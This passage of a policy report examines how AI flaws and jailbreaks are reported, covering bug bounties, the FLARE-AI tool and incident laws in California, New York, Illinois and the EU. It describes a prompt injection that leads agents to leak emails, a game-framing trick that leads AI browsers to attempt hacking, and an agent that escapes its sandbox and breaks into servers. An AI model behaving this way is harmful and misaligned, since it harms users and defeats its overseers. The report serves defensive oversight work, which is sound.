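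Punto Informatico also notes that researchers at Parameter Labs earlier received only $5,000 for a flaw that let them read private chats. The new maximum is much higher than either company's reward for a universal biological jailbreak. Bounties reflect how hard a flaw is to find and what other buyers might pay for it, as well as how serious it is, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI thinks stolen chats are worse than biological weapons.

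OpenAI asks security researchers to keep a vulnerability confidential until it authorises release, which it aims to do within 90 days of the report. It credits reporters in its advisories if they ask. Anthropic sets no target for release, but it supports the researcher's right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. It also lets researchers report similar vulnerabilities to other companies. Participants in the biology bounties have no comparable right to publish.

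### The proposals of 2025

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for standard reports, broader disclosure programmes with safe harbours, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The position paper has 34 authors from computer science, security, law, social science and policy.

The standard report would identify the system, the time of the test, the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it breaks. Tags would help the recipient decide how urgent the flaw is. For harmful answers, Longpre and Appel recommend adding statistics on how often relevant prompts produce them. This would handle unreliable behaviour better than OpenAI's 50% rule, because an engineer could see that a failure occurs one time in ten and judge whether that is too often.

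The paper recommended that developers' programmes cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. It supplied legal wording for a safe harbour under which a developer would not sue a researcher without evidence that they had broken the testing rules. Anthropic's current promise is weaker because it depends on Anthropic's own judgement of the researcher's good faith. The paper also recommended a reporting interface where people could submit anonymously and discuss the flaw while the developer worked on it. Many companies offered only an email address, which is still how Anthropic and xAI receive many reports about their models.

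A proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to the affected parties, who might include model developers, app makers, hosting services and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the delay before publication and consider requests for more time. Anthropic currently asks a researcher whose vulnerability affects several AI services to write to each one separately. A researcher can manage this for two companies but can't identify every app that uses a model, because companies often don't announce which models their products use.

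The proposals have support from inside the industry, since the authors' affiliations include Google and Microsoft, though not OpenAI or Anthropic. The affiliations also include HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which have a commercial interest in more bounty programmes but also long experience of running them. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty is a partial step towards the broader scope the authors wanted. The closest thing to the proposed centre is FLARE-AI's reporting tool. Since July 2026, it has been able to send reports into CERT/CC's coordination process, but developers can choose whether to take part.

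### Complaints about secrecy and grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most strongly to the confidentiality terms of the biology bounties. The NDA for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic forbids participants from disclosing any jailbreak outside the programme without its consent, even after a fix. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but Anthropic may publish the data they submit and keep using it indefinitely.

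These terms go well beyond what a company needs to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. A participant might not be free to warn a rival developer that a jailbreak also worked on its model, or to tell a government that the company had taken six months to fix a flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some researchers publish on social media rather than sign, so strict secrecy may lead to more dangerous disclosures.

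Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) offers an open form where anyone, including researchers outside the bounties, can report universal jailbreaks on biological threats. Anthropic also links to it from its general page on reporting content, and the mailboxes accept jailbreaks too. The claim that these researchers have nowhere safe to send such a jailbreak therefore goes too far. But it is fair if "safe" means that a researcher knows what to expect, because Anthropic does not promise on either page to reply, pay or refrain from legal action.

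The other main complaint is about how developers grade reports. Anthropic pays biology participants according to an internal rubric and at its sole discretion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to underrate severity, because a serious jailbreak undermines their claims about how well their safeguards held up in testing. Gleave's experience at FAR.AI somewhat supports this. FAR.AI has personal contacts at several developers, but finds that even these developers listen, then dispute severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Gleave has an interest in better terms for testers, and a developer may sometimes be right to dispute a rating.

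They also suggest that developers may ignore reports for fear of lawsuits, since a record that a developer knew of a danger could help someone prove negligence. They give no example of this, and xAI's silence could just as well mean that nobody was checking the mailbox.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs should continue to cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers. Developers would publish their grading criteria, and an independent expert would ideally hear appeals. They also want year-round programmes for all serious kinds of harm. OpenAI and Anthropic now have such programmes for biology, though only for people they accept.

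### Developers' reasons for limits

Developers have good reasons not to accept every report. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) links Google's freeze on its bounty for open-source software to a large number of poorly researched, AI-generated reports. Technology companies say the volume makes it harder to find real vulnerabilities. A bounty for jailbreaks could easily attract even more submissions, because anyone can type a question into a chatbot and send in the answer.

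Anthropic closes false or purely theoretical reports from AI tools and requires reporters to check each finding themselves. OpenAI pays more for reports with reliable demonstrations, because these save its engineers time. Hacktron AI's use of Claude shows that banning AI-assisted reports altogether would be a mistake. Developers can also use AI for some of the checking. OpenAI's engineers already use its models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes.

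The effort triage takes is a reasonable argument for a narrow scope, especially in biology, where few people are qualified to judge whether an answer is dangerous. It is a weaker argument for keeping grading criteria secret, because researchers who knew what counted as serious could discard their less serious findings before submitting them. Anthropic says that a shared standard of severity would help developers triage new findings.

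Secrecy is easier to justify when publication could help an attacker. Unlike an ordinary software vulnerability, a jailbreak may need no technical skill to use, and it may still work on another company's model after one developer has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, so their proposed NDA would keep the prompts secret. The remaining disagreement is over whether a researcher may say that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the fix took. Those details would help an attacker very little, and neither company explains in its published terms why a researcher should need permission to release them after a fix.

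## How scattered contact points affect outside scrutiny

A flaw that affects several companies' models should be reported to each of them, and each has its own form and rules. While developing FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, Longpre and colleagues examined how much work this creates for the person who found the flaw. They compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and between June and August 2025 they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC.

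The extra work also affects people who never file a report. To judge how well a developer deals with flaws, outsiders need to know what people have reported and what the developer did about it. The study is good evidence that the forms are inconsistent, but it provides less evidence about how many reports get lost as a result.

### The 12 systems

Four of the forms belong to developers. CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency, and the non-profit MITRE runs ATLAS, which catalogues attacks on AI systems. AVID, AIID and AIAAIC are public databases of AI failures, and 0DIN is Mozilla's bug bounty for AI. The OECD's entry is a reporting framework that some governments use internally, so members of the public can't yet submit reports through it.

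| System | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Route to public disclosure | Process for sharing or coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne form) | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google (AI vulnerability form) | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd form) | 4 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (content form) | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No | No |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
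| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | No | Yes |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | No | Yes | No |
| 0DIN | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AIID | 7 | 19 | Yes | Yes | No |
| AIAAIC | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | No |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | No | Yes | Yes |

Nine of the 12 developers have a route to public disclosure, and eight have some process for sharing reports or coordinating with other bodies. A "yes" in the last column means only that a process exists. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

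Only three systems allow anonymity, which matters to a researcher who may have broken a developer's terms of service. One of the three, AIID, is a public database, so it is a poor place to report an unfixed flaw. A researcher could report such a flaw in a Google or OpenAI model anonymously only through CERT/CC.

Reporting to Anthropic anonymously may have since become harder. HackerOne, which runs Anthropic's form, began requiring researchers to verify their identities in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026). Anthropic may still accept a report without a name, but HackerOne would presumably know who sent it. Longpre and colleagues looked at most of the forms between July and September 2025, so other details may be out of date too.

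### Five problems for the person reporting

The most basic of the five problems Longpre and colleagues identify is that people don't know where to report flaws. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to were unaware of the reporting options, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic, or couldn't tell which one applied to the flaw they had found. Even fewer knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. They were also unsure whether they could stay anonymous and what would happen after they sent a report. The researchers were specialists, mostly in North America and Europe, and ordinary users probably know less.

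Someone who finds a reporting form may still not know whether it covers the flaw they want to report. Google sorts prompt-based attacks into four categories and accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme. The incident databases also classify harms differently from one another, so outsiders who want to combine their records must reclassify many of them by hand.

The third problem is what the forms collect. MITRE's has 53 fields and OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has seven. A long form gives the people doing triage more information, but it also makes reporters more likely to give up. It can still omit useful information. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they badly need to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, yet only Google and CERT/CC collect this.

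Reports also tend to stay with the organisation that first receives them. Researchers who wanted to warn everyone affected said they often had to enter largely the same information in many forms. Coordinating bodies do pass reports on, but they have no common machine-readable format for doing so.

The last problem is legal danger. A tester who finds that an image model will produce child sexual abuse material can commit a crime just by possessing such an image, even if it is synthetic. Some of these offences carry *strict liability*, so a prosecutor does not have to prove guilty intent. The screenshots that would strengthen any other report could therefore incriminate the person who sends them. Of the 12 systems, only AIID gives guidance on this, though Google's vulnerability programme directs researchers to a separate process for illegal content. Without guidance, a cautious tester might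 reasonably delete everything and not report the problem.

### A flaw in three companies' models

Suppose a researcher discovers that hidden text on a web page can make AI agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI send a user's private emails to a stranger. All three companies accept reports of this kind of flaw through their vulnerability forms. Anthropic's form has 5 required fields, Google's has 8 or 9, and OpenAI's has 4, so she must complete 17 or 18 fields to report it to all three. If she also wants CERT/CC to warn other companies, she must complete 13 more, which brings the total to 30 or 31. FLARE-AI's single form has 6 required fields.

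The number of fields is only a rough guide to the effort. She can paste the same description into every form, but the steps to reproduce the flaw could take her an afternoon to write because the three agents behave differently. She would have to do that work however the forms were designed. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting to a dozen organisations could take a day or more, though they don't explain how they got that figure. A professional would probably put up with three forms, but someone who found the flaw by accident might stop after one.

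The six required fields also give recipients less information. They cover an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the impacts and the time. CERT/CC would probably have to write back for some details that its own form collects at the start. A researcher who fills in every field would complete between 49 and 68 on the four separate forms, or between 17 and 30 on FLARE-AI's. That reduction is nearer 60% than the 80% that the required fields suggest.

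Most of the developers' vulnerability forms would not accept a jailbreak report. FLARE-AI accepts any kind of flaw, which may help a researcher more than having fewer fields to complete.

### How FLARE-AI classifies and routes a report

A person who opens the FLARE-AI form first answers three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

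If the person answers "yes" to the last question, the normal process stops and they get advice on which authorities to contact. Child safety experts had suggested that the person send the evidence to the authorities and a separate report, without any illegal material, through FLARE-AI. Blocking the report is safer for the person who found the flaw, but the developer may not learn what its model can do unless an authority passes the warning on.

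The other two answers determine the type of report. A flaw that has caused harm is reported as a security incident if malicious use is possible and as a real-world incident otherwise. A flaw that has not caused harm is reported as a vulnerability if an attacker could exploit it and as a hazard if the danger doesn't depend on anyone's bad intent. The flaw in the email example, which has not yet harmed anyone, is a vulnerability.

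The researcher then sees only the fields that apply to her case, such as how much access an attacker would need. When she selects the affected products, FLARE-AI shows her the usage policies that the flaw may violate. On the last page, it suggests sending the report to the three developers, because she named their products, and to CERT/CC, because the flaw is a security vulnerability. If the trick had already cost someone their savings, the suggested recipients would include incident databases. She can change the selection, or download the report and send it herself. FLARE-AI's server keeps no copy unless she chooses to send it, and she can leave out her contact details.

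The report is machine-readable, so CERT/CC can convert it to its own layout automatically. Under the design, developers receive the full technical details and incident databases receive only what is safe to publish. The tool does not submit reports to regulators. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a way to coordinate the affected organisations, not to meet developers' legal duties.

### What outsiders cannot see

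Some flaws probably go unreported. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* cites Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the university's Software Engineering Institute and advised the FLARE-AI team. She thinks many AI flaws have likely gone unreported because there was no formal structure for reporting them. Nobody can check this directly, since unreported flaws leave no record, but it is consistent with how few researchers knew where to report.

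McIlvenny also says that people often report a flaw to only one vendor because they are not looking for the same weakness in other companies' products. If that vendor quietly fixes its own model, its competitors' users remain exposed. An outsider comparing the companies would see no sign of a problem at any of them.

Someone determined to report a problem can reach more than one company under the present arrangements. *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) describes a trick that the company LayerX used against several AI web browsers, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. Convincing the underlying model that it was playing a game could lead the browser to try to hack a website. LayerX says that the companies responsible have fixed the problem. But LayerX could have its staff contact each company, while a student or an ordinary user has no staff to do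 this.

People who report the same flaw to several places create duplicates. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that reports with slightly different prompts could flood a shared system, and suggested software that would match reports by meaning rather than exact wording. Duplicates also distort counts of flaws, because ten entries in four databases may describe the same one.

Zhu and colleagues write that many jailbreaks end up on social media instead of going to a developer. A public post can help outside scrutiny because every affected company can read it, as can journalists and regulators, and nobody can quietly file it away. Attackers can read it too, but a researcher who has had an automatic reply from one company and silence from another may still think posting is the only way to get a response.

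Scattered contact points hurt outside scrutiny most by preventing outsiders from counting the reports a developer has received, fixed or ignored. xAI sent Barton-Cooper only an automated response about his universal jailbreak, and he can't know how many other people had the same experience. When few flaws in a company's models are publicly known, the models may be unusually safe, the reporting forms may be hard to find, or the company may not disclose the reports it gets. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, who co-led FLARE-AI's development, told Knight that without coordinated disclosure there are "no external mechanisms to enforce transparency".

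FLARE-AI would not fill this gap on its own, because it does not store the reports centrally. CERT/CC or one of the databases would have to publish figures from the copies it received. Even then, outsiders would learn nothing about reports sent straight to a developer.

### Whether a shared form would help

Longpre and colleagues did not measure whether FLARE-AI increases reporting, speeds up triage or leads to faster repairs, leaving these questions to later research. They asked security researchers who had already found real flaws to report them using early versions of the form, and the participants pointed out ambiguous terms and a missing "unknown" option. These sessions improved the form, but they did not compare it with existing forms, so they can't show that people would complete more reports.

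The people who diagnosed the problem also built the proposed remedy, FLARE-AI, and expect it to "accelerate remediation". Some of them work at Hugging Face, Google or CERT/CC, which could receive the reports. These connections are a reason to wait for an independent test before accepting that prediction. They give less reason to doubt the comparison of the forms, which anyone can repeat.

There is little evidence of adoption so far. At the launch on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues called FLARE-AI a demo and said that delivery was "not fully active", with only a few organisations receiving reports. One working connection is to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC experts review each report and, if they think it justified, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models.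 They can also assign a CVE identifier, a public reference number for the vulnerability. No figures seem to have appeared since the launch on how many reports people have sent through FLARE-AI or how many led to a fix.

Software security offers some comparable evidence. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Arora, Krishnan and two co-authors, which found that disclosure made software companies release fixes much faster. This supports letting outsiders report flaws and eventually publish them, but it doesn't show that one shared reporting form works better than several, because software companies have kept their own forms.

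Easier reporting could also add to the large number of AI-generated reports that bounty programmes already receive. Ng writes that HackerOne received 22% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. HackerOne has expanded its triage team and now uses AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates.

Apple responded to a similar surge in reports by limiting how many each researcher can submit. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* describes how Bynario, an Italian startup, found a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac but couldn't report it because Apple had blocked further submissions. Apple has since contacted Bynario.

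Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that floods of mostly minor reports are a common challenge for initiatives like FLARE-AI. The tool could make the problem worse, because a worthless report sent to a dozen recipients wastes the time of a dozen triage teams. It could also reduce the work if CERT/CC checked each report once for everyone, but CERT/CC would need enough staff and the recipients would have to trust its judgement.

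### One channel or several

Separate channels can send each report directly to someone with the right expertise, such as a biologist for a chatbot's answer about pathogens or a security engineer for a leaked email. A developer can also tailor a form to its own products. Several developers told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted a way to identify the exact session in which a flaw appeared, such as an automatically generated link. This is easier to build into a company's own chatbot than into a form shared by all companies.

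Separate channels also help keep reports confidential, because an unfixed flaw is less likely to leak if fewer people know about it. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes an OpenAI plan for flaws discovered by AI that lets the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. A researcher who sends a report to a dozen organisations at once takes that decision away from the maintainers, who have to prepare the fix.

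Separate channels also avoid a single point of failure. If all reports about AI went through one inbox, a limit like Apple's or a cyberattack could stop reports about every company's models. Bynario at least had the option of trying CERT/CC, which accepts reports about any vendor's products.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge two dangers in centralising reports. The first is that a store of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for attackers, which is partly why FLARE-AI does not keep one. Some risk remains because every recipient holds a copy, and an attacker needs to breach only the least secure of them. The second is that large companies would benefit most. They can pay engineers to connect their systems to machine-readable reports, while a small developer may have to sort through them by hand, so its users could wait longer for a fix.

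The strongest argument for central coordination is that someone has to see reports about many companies to notice a weakness they share. McIlvenny expects CERT/CC to spot shared weaknesses in the reports it receives through FLARE-AI. Bugcrowd also supports central coordination, arguing that in software security it has been critical to informing all affected companies before a flaw becomes public. Bugcrowd has a commercial interest, but the software practice it describes is well established.

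Most objections are to a central store or triage team, and a shared form requires neither. A researcher could fill in one form, and a biologist at one company and a security engineer at another could both read it. This seems better for most flaws, provided that recipients can filter out junk reports. A method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon is different, because each extra copy of the report is dangerous. The finder should probably still report it directly to the developer, or to a coordinator that can warn other developers in confidence.

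A bill in Congress would create a national database of AI flaws. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the office of Rep. Deborah Ross, compares it to the National Vulnerability Database, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs for software. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), NIST would build the database or adapt an existing one, and could let a university or research institution maintain it. The definition of a flaw is almost word for word the one in the FLARE-AI paper, and Knight reports that members of the FLARE-AI team advised on the bill.

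NIST's involvement would partly address Chowdhury's other concern, that a reporting scheme needs a credible and authoritative organisation behind it. But the programme would be voluntary. Ross's office describes it as a way for developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models, although the text also provides for universities, non-profits and others to share information. A researcher could perhaps record a flaw that a developer had ignored, but the developer would still not have to reveal how many other reports it had received.

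The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously, but the full House doesn't seem to have voted on it, and it faces the same January deadline as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The committee also approved a similar bill on AI incidents in September 2024 (Axios, *House Science advances two AI bills*, 2024), but that bill never became law.

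## Incident reports and contact points that the law requires

Participation in the national flaw database that Congress is considering would be voluntary, but California and the European Union already require developers to report certain incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. The three states define a reportable event in nearly the same way, and their definitions leave out much that most people would call serious. The state laws and two European ones also require developers to provide contact points, some for the public and some only for officials.

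### What California counts as a critical safety incident

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The four categories of reportable incident are almost the same as those in the law's whistleblower rules: harmful theft of or tampering with a model's weights, a catastrophic risk that materializes, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk.

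A developer has to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, not if it leads only to a loss of property. If a foreign government copied the weights of a company's best model and used them discreetly, the company would probably have no duty to tell Cal OES.

The threshold for a catastrophic risk is again more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards the $1 billion. The definition also excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form without an AI model.

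In the first example in this report, a person follows a chatbot's instructions for making a toxic gas and ends up in hospital. Under these limits, the developer would probably not have to report the case to California. One injury is far below the threshold, and a chatbot that answers a badly phrased request is not out of control in the usual sense.

### The 15-day and 24-hour deadlines

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

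The 24-hour rule helps less than it seems to, because it applies only to events that already meet the definition, and three of the four categories require that harm has already occurred. If a developer found that its agent had entered a hospital's network and could switch off equipment there, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell anyone until a patient was harmed, unless the agent had also deceived the developer. Most companies would call the hospital anyway, but the law sets no deadline for doing so.

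SB 53 also leaves open when a developer "discovers" an incident. Engineers may notice strange network traffic and need another month to establish that a model was deliberately hiding it. A cautious lawyer would start the reporting period on the day the engineers noticed the traffic, but a company that preferred to wait could argue for the later date.

### What happens to a report in California

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit incident reports confidentially. A report must give the date, a short, plain description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether the event was associated with the developer's internal use of a model.

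An outsider would find the third item difficult. For example, whether a model deceived its developer depends on logs that only the developer has. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public, so members of the public cannot be sure that anyone will read their reports. SB 53 also does not require Cal OES to reply to them.

Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and explains in writing. They are one of the few ways a public authority can learn about a model that a company has not released. Their value will depend on how detailed they are, and SB 53 sets no minimum for that.

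The public can see very little of this material because incident reports and the internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public-records law. Cal OES and the Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

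Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report for the Legislature and the Governor with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first report may be nearly empty, which could mean that there were no critical safety incidents in 2026 or that developers read the definition narrowly. Outsiders won't be able to tell which from an anonymised count.

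The Institute for Law & AI criticises SB 53 for leaving it unclear what a report will lead to. It also points out that a company does not have to tell Cal OES about the kind of danger that its covered employees can report, although a large developer should mention it in its internal-use summaries and published risk assessments.

Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer fails to report an incident. The law lists no such penalty for smaller frontier developers, though they must also report incidents.

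### New York's 72 hours

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same four categories of critical safety incident as California's reporting duty, though its first version did not. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended, final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought several definitions into line with California's but kept a deadline shorter than California's.

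A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. Including reasonable belief makes it harder to delay a report by leaving an investigation unfinished. The two dates may be weeks apart, and the "or" leaves some doubt about which applies, but the earlier one is the safer reading. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

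Reports go to the Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust office (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Like Cal OES, DIGIT must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. It must also consider passing reports to the Attorney General. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the Attorney General announced a unit for AI enforcement on 17 November 2026. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

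New York has somewhat more control than California over what developers send. Large developers can propose their own schedule for internal-use summaries, but DIGIT must agree to it, and the department's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines. DIGIT can also write regulations that require more reporting, including information about what happened after an incident. Under the statute alone, as in California, a developer that learns more after its first report may amend that report but doesn't have to.

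Incident reports are exempt from New York's public-records law. DIGIT's annual reports start on 1 January 2028, a year after California's, and in them the office must also recommend any changes it thinks the law needs.

RAISE applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. This limit makes no difference for a popular chatbot, but a company could argue that the law does not cover an unreleased model that it trains and tests outside the state.

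### Illinois and its two recipients

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It uses the same four categories, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act's definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to California's and New York's.

In Illinois, developers must send each report to both the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. They have 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This wording is clearer than New York's, which includes an alternative starting point. The 24-hour rule, the public-records exemption and the maximum penalties closely follow the other states' laws.

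Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of the substantive duties, including publishing a safety framework and hiring an independent auditor, begin only in 2028. But the section on incidents has no delayed start, so developers should expect to report from 1 January 2027. The emergency management agency has until January 2029 to produce its first annual report, so an incident in early 2027 might not appear even in an anonymised total for almost two years.

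### Contact points under the state laws

All three states require a frontier developer to publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Besides the model's release date, languages and intended uses, the report must contain "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate with the frontier developer". A "natural person" is a human being rather than a company.

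This is the closest any of the state laws comes to a public reporting channel, but none of them requires the developer to have someone read the messages, acknowledge them or send a safety concern to the safety team. A general customer support form would probably be enough. Developers can also put the transparency report inside a larger document, such as the long technical description that often accompanies a new model, so the contact details could be on a page that few users will open. A developer that uses its model only in-house does not have to publish a transparency report.

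New York and Illinois have a stricter rule for contact with officials. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement must give the developer's business names and addresses, its main owners, and the names and contact details of a first, second and third contact. The first contact is responsible for receiving the state's inquiries about the law. The developer must update the statement when its information materially changes, and otherwise renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois.

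The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York has opened its registration portal, which OpenAI and Anthropic must use. Either state can charge a developer $1,000 for every day it fails to file. A New York spokesperson declined to detail how the state would act against companies that do not register.

Both states will publish lists of the companies that have filed, but will leave out the contacts. This protects the three employees named by each company from getting too many messages. Officials will be able to call a contact or either of two deputies at every large developer, but a researcher who has found a dangerous flaw will still have to use a form or a mailbox.

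### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU AI Act covers more models than the American state laws do, and a different set of harms. Its incident duty applies to providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American states. Article 55 requires these providers to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. They must report "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

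A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One victim is enough to require a report to the AI Office, even if the link to the model is indirect. The developer of the chatbot that gave the toxic-gas instructions would therefore probably have to report the person's hospital stay to the AI Office, although it would not have to report it to California.

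The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines. Developers can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A signatory's deadline runs from the time it becomes aware that its model was involved, and depends on the harm:

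| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

The law treats a power failure as more urgent than a death, probably because a failure in one part of a network can spread while officials still have time to act.

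The signatory must report if it has good reason to suspect that its model led to the harm. It sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days. The AI Office should therefore learn the cause and the remedy, which the American states might not. Signatories also agree to tell users and companies that build on their models about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents to the developer or the authorities.

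A company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, has the same duty under the Act but no fixed deadline. The Commission was due to gain the power on 2 August 2026 to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### European contact points

A developer based outside the EU must appoint an *authorised representative* in the EU before it puts a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative keeps the developer's technical documentation and cooperates with the AI Office, and officials can deal with the representative instead of the developer. A representative that believes the developer is breaking its duties under the Act must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. The Act does not make the representative a channel for reports from the public.

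The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires the companies it covers to name a single electronic contact point for national authorities and the Commission, and to state which languages those officials can use. Companies must also name a contact point for users that is quick and easy to use. They must let users choose how to communicate and may not rely solely on automated tools.

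The last requirement goes further than the American "mechanism", since a user who received only an automatic acknowledgement could reasonably complain. But the DSA applies to intermediary services, such as hosting, online platforms and search engines, and whether a chatbot is one of these is not settled. A chatbot's web search function or its pages for sharing conversations fit the categories better than its ordinary answers do. A developer might therefore have to provide a human contact for one part of its product but not for another.

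### The duties compared

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES; a suitable authority for the 24-hour report | Exempt from public-records law; anonymised annual report from 2027 | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
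| New York, RAISE | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | DIGIT; a suitable authority for the 24-hour report | Exempt from public-records law; anonymised information in annual reports from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; a suitable authority for the 24-hour report | Exempt from public-records law; anonymised information in annual reports, the first by January 2029 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only |
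| EU, AI Act | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for signatories to the Code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### A break-in during a test

Suppose that on the morning of Monday 1 March 2027, engineers at a large developer in San Francisco find that an AI agent left its test environment over the weekend. They had been measuring its hacking skills on a network they thought was sealed. The agent got onto the internet, broke into another company's servers, copied some files and stopped. It injured nobody, and the other company spends $2 million on repairs. This hypothetical case resembles what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

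Three of the four categories in California's definition clearly do not fit. The incident did not involve the weights of the developer's model, the loss of control caused no death or injury, and $2 million is far below $1 billion. A regulator could argue that the break-in was a catastrophic risk that materialized on a small scale. However, the definition of catastrophic risk itself includes the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion, so the developer would have the better argument.

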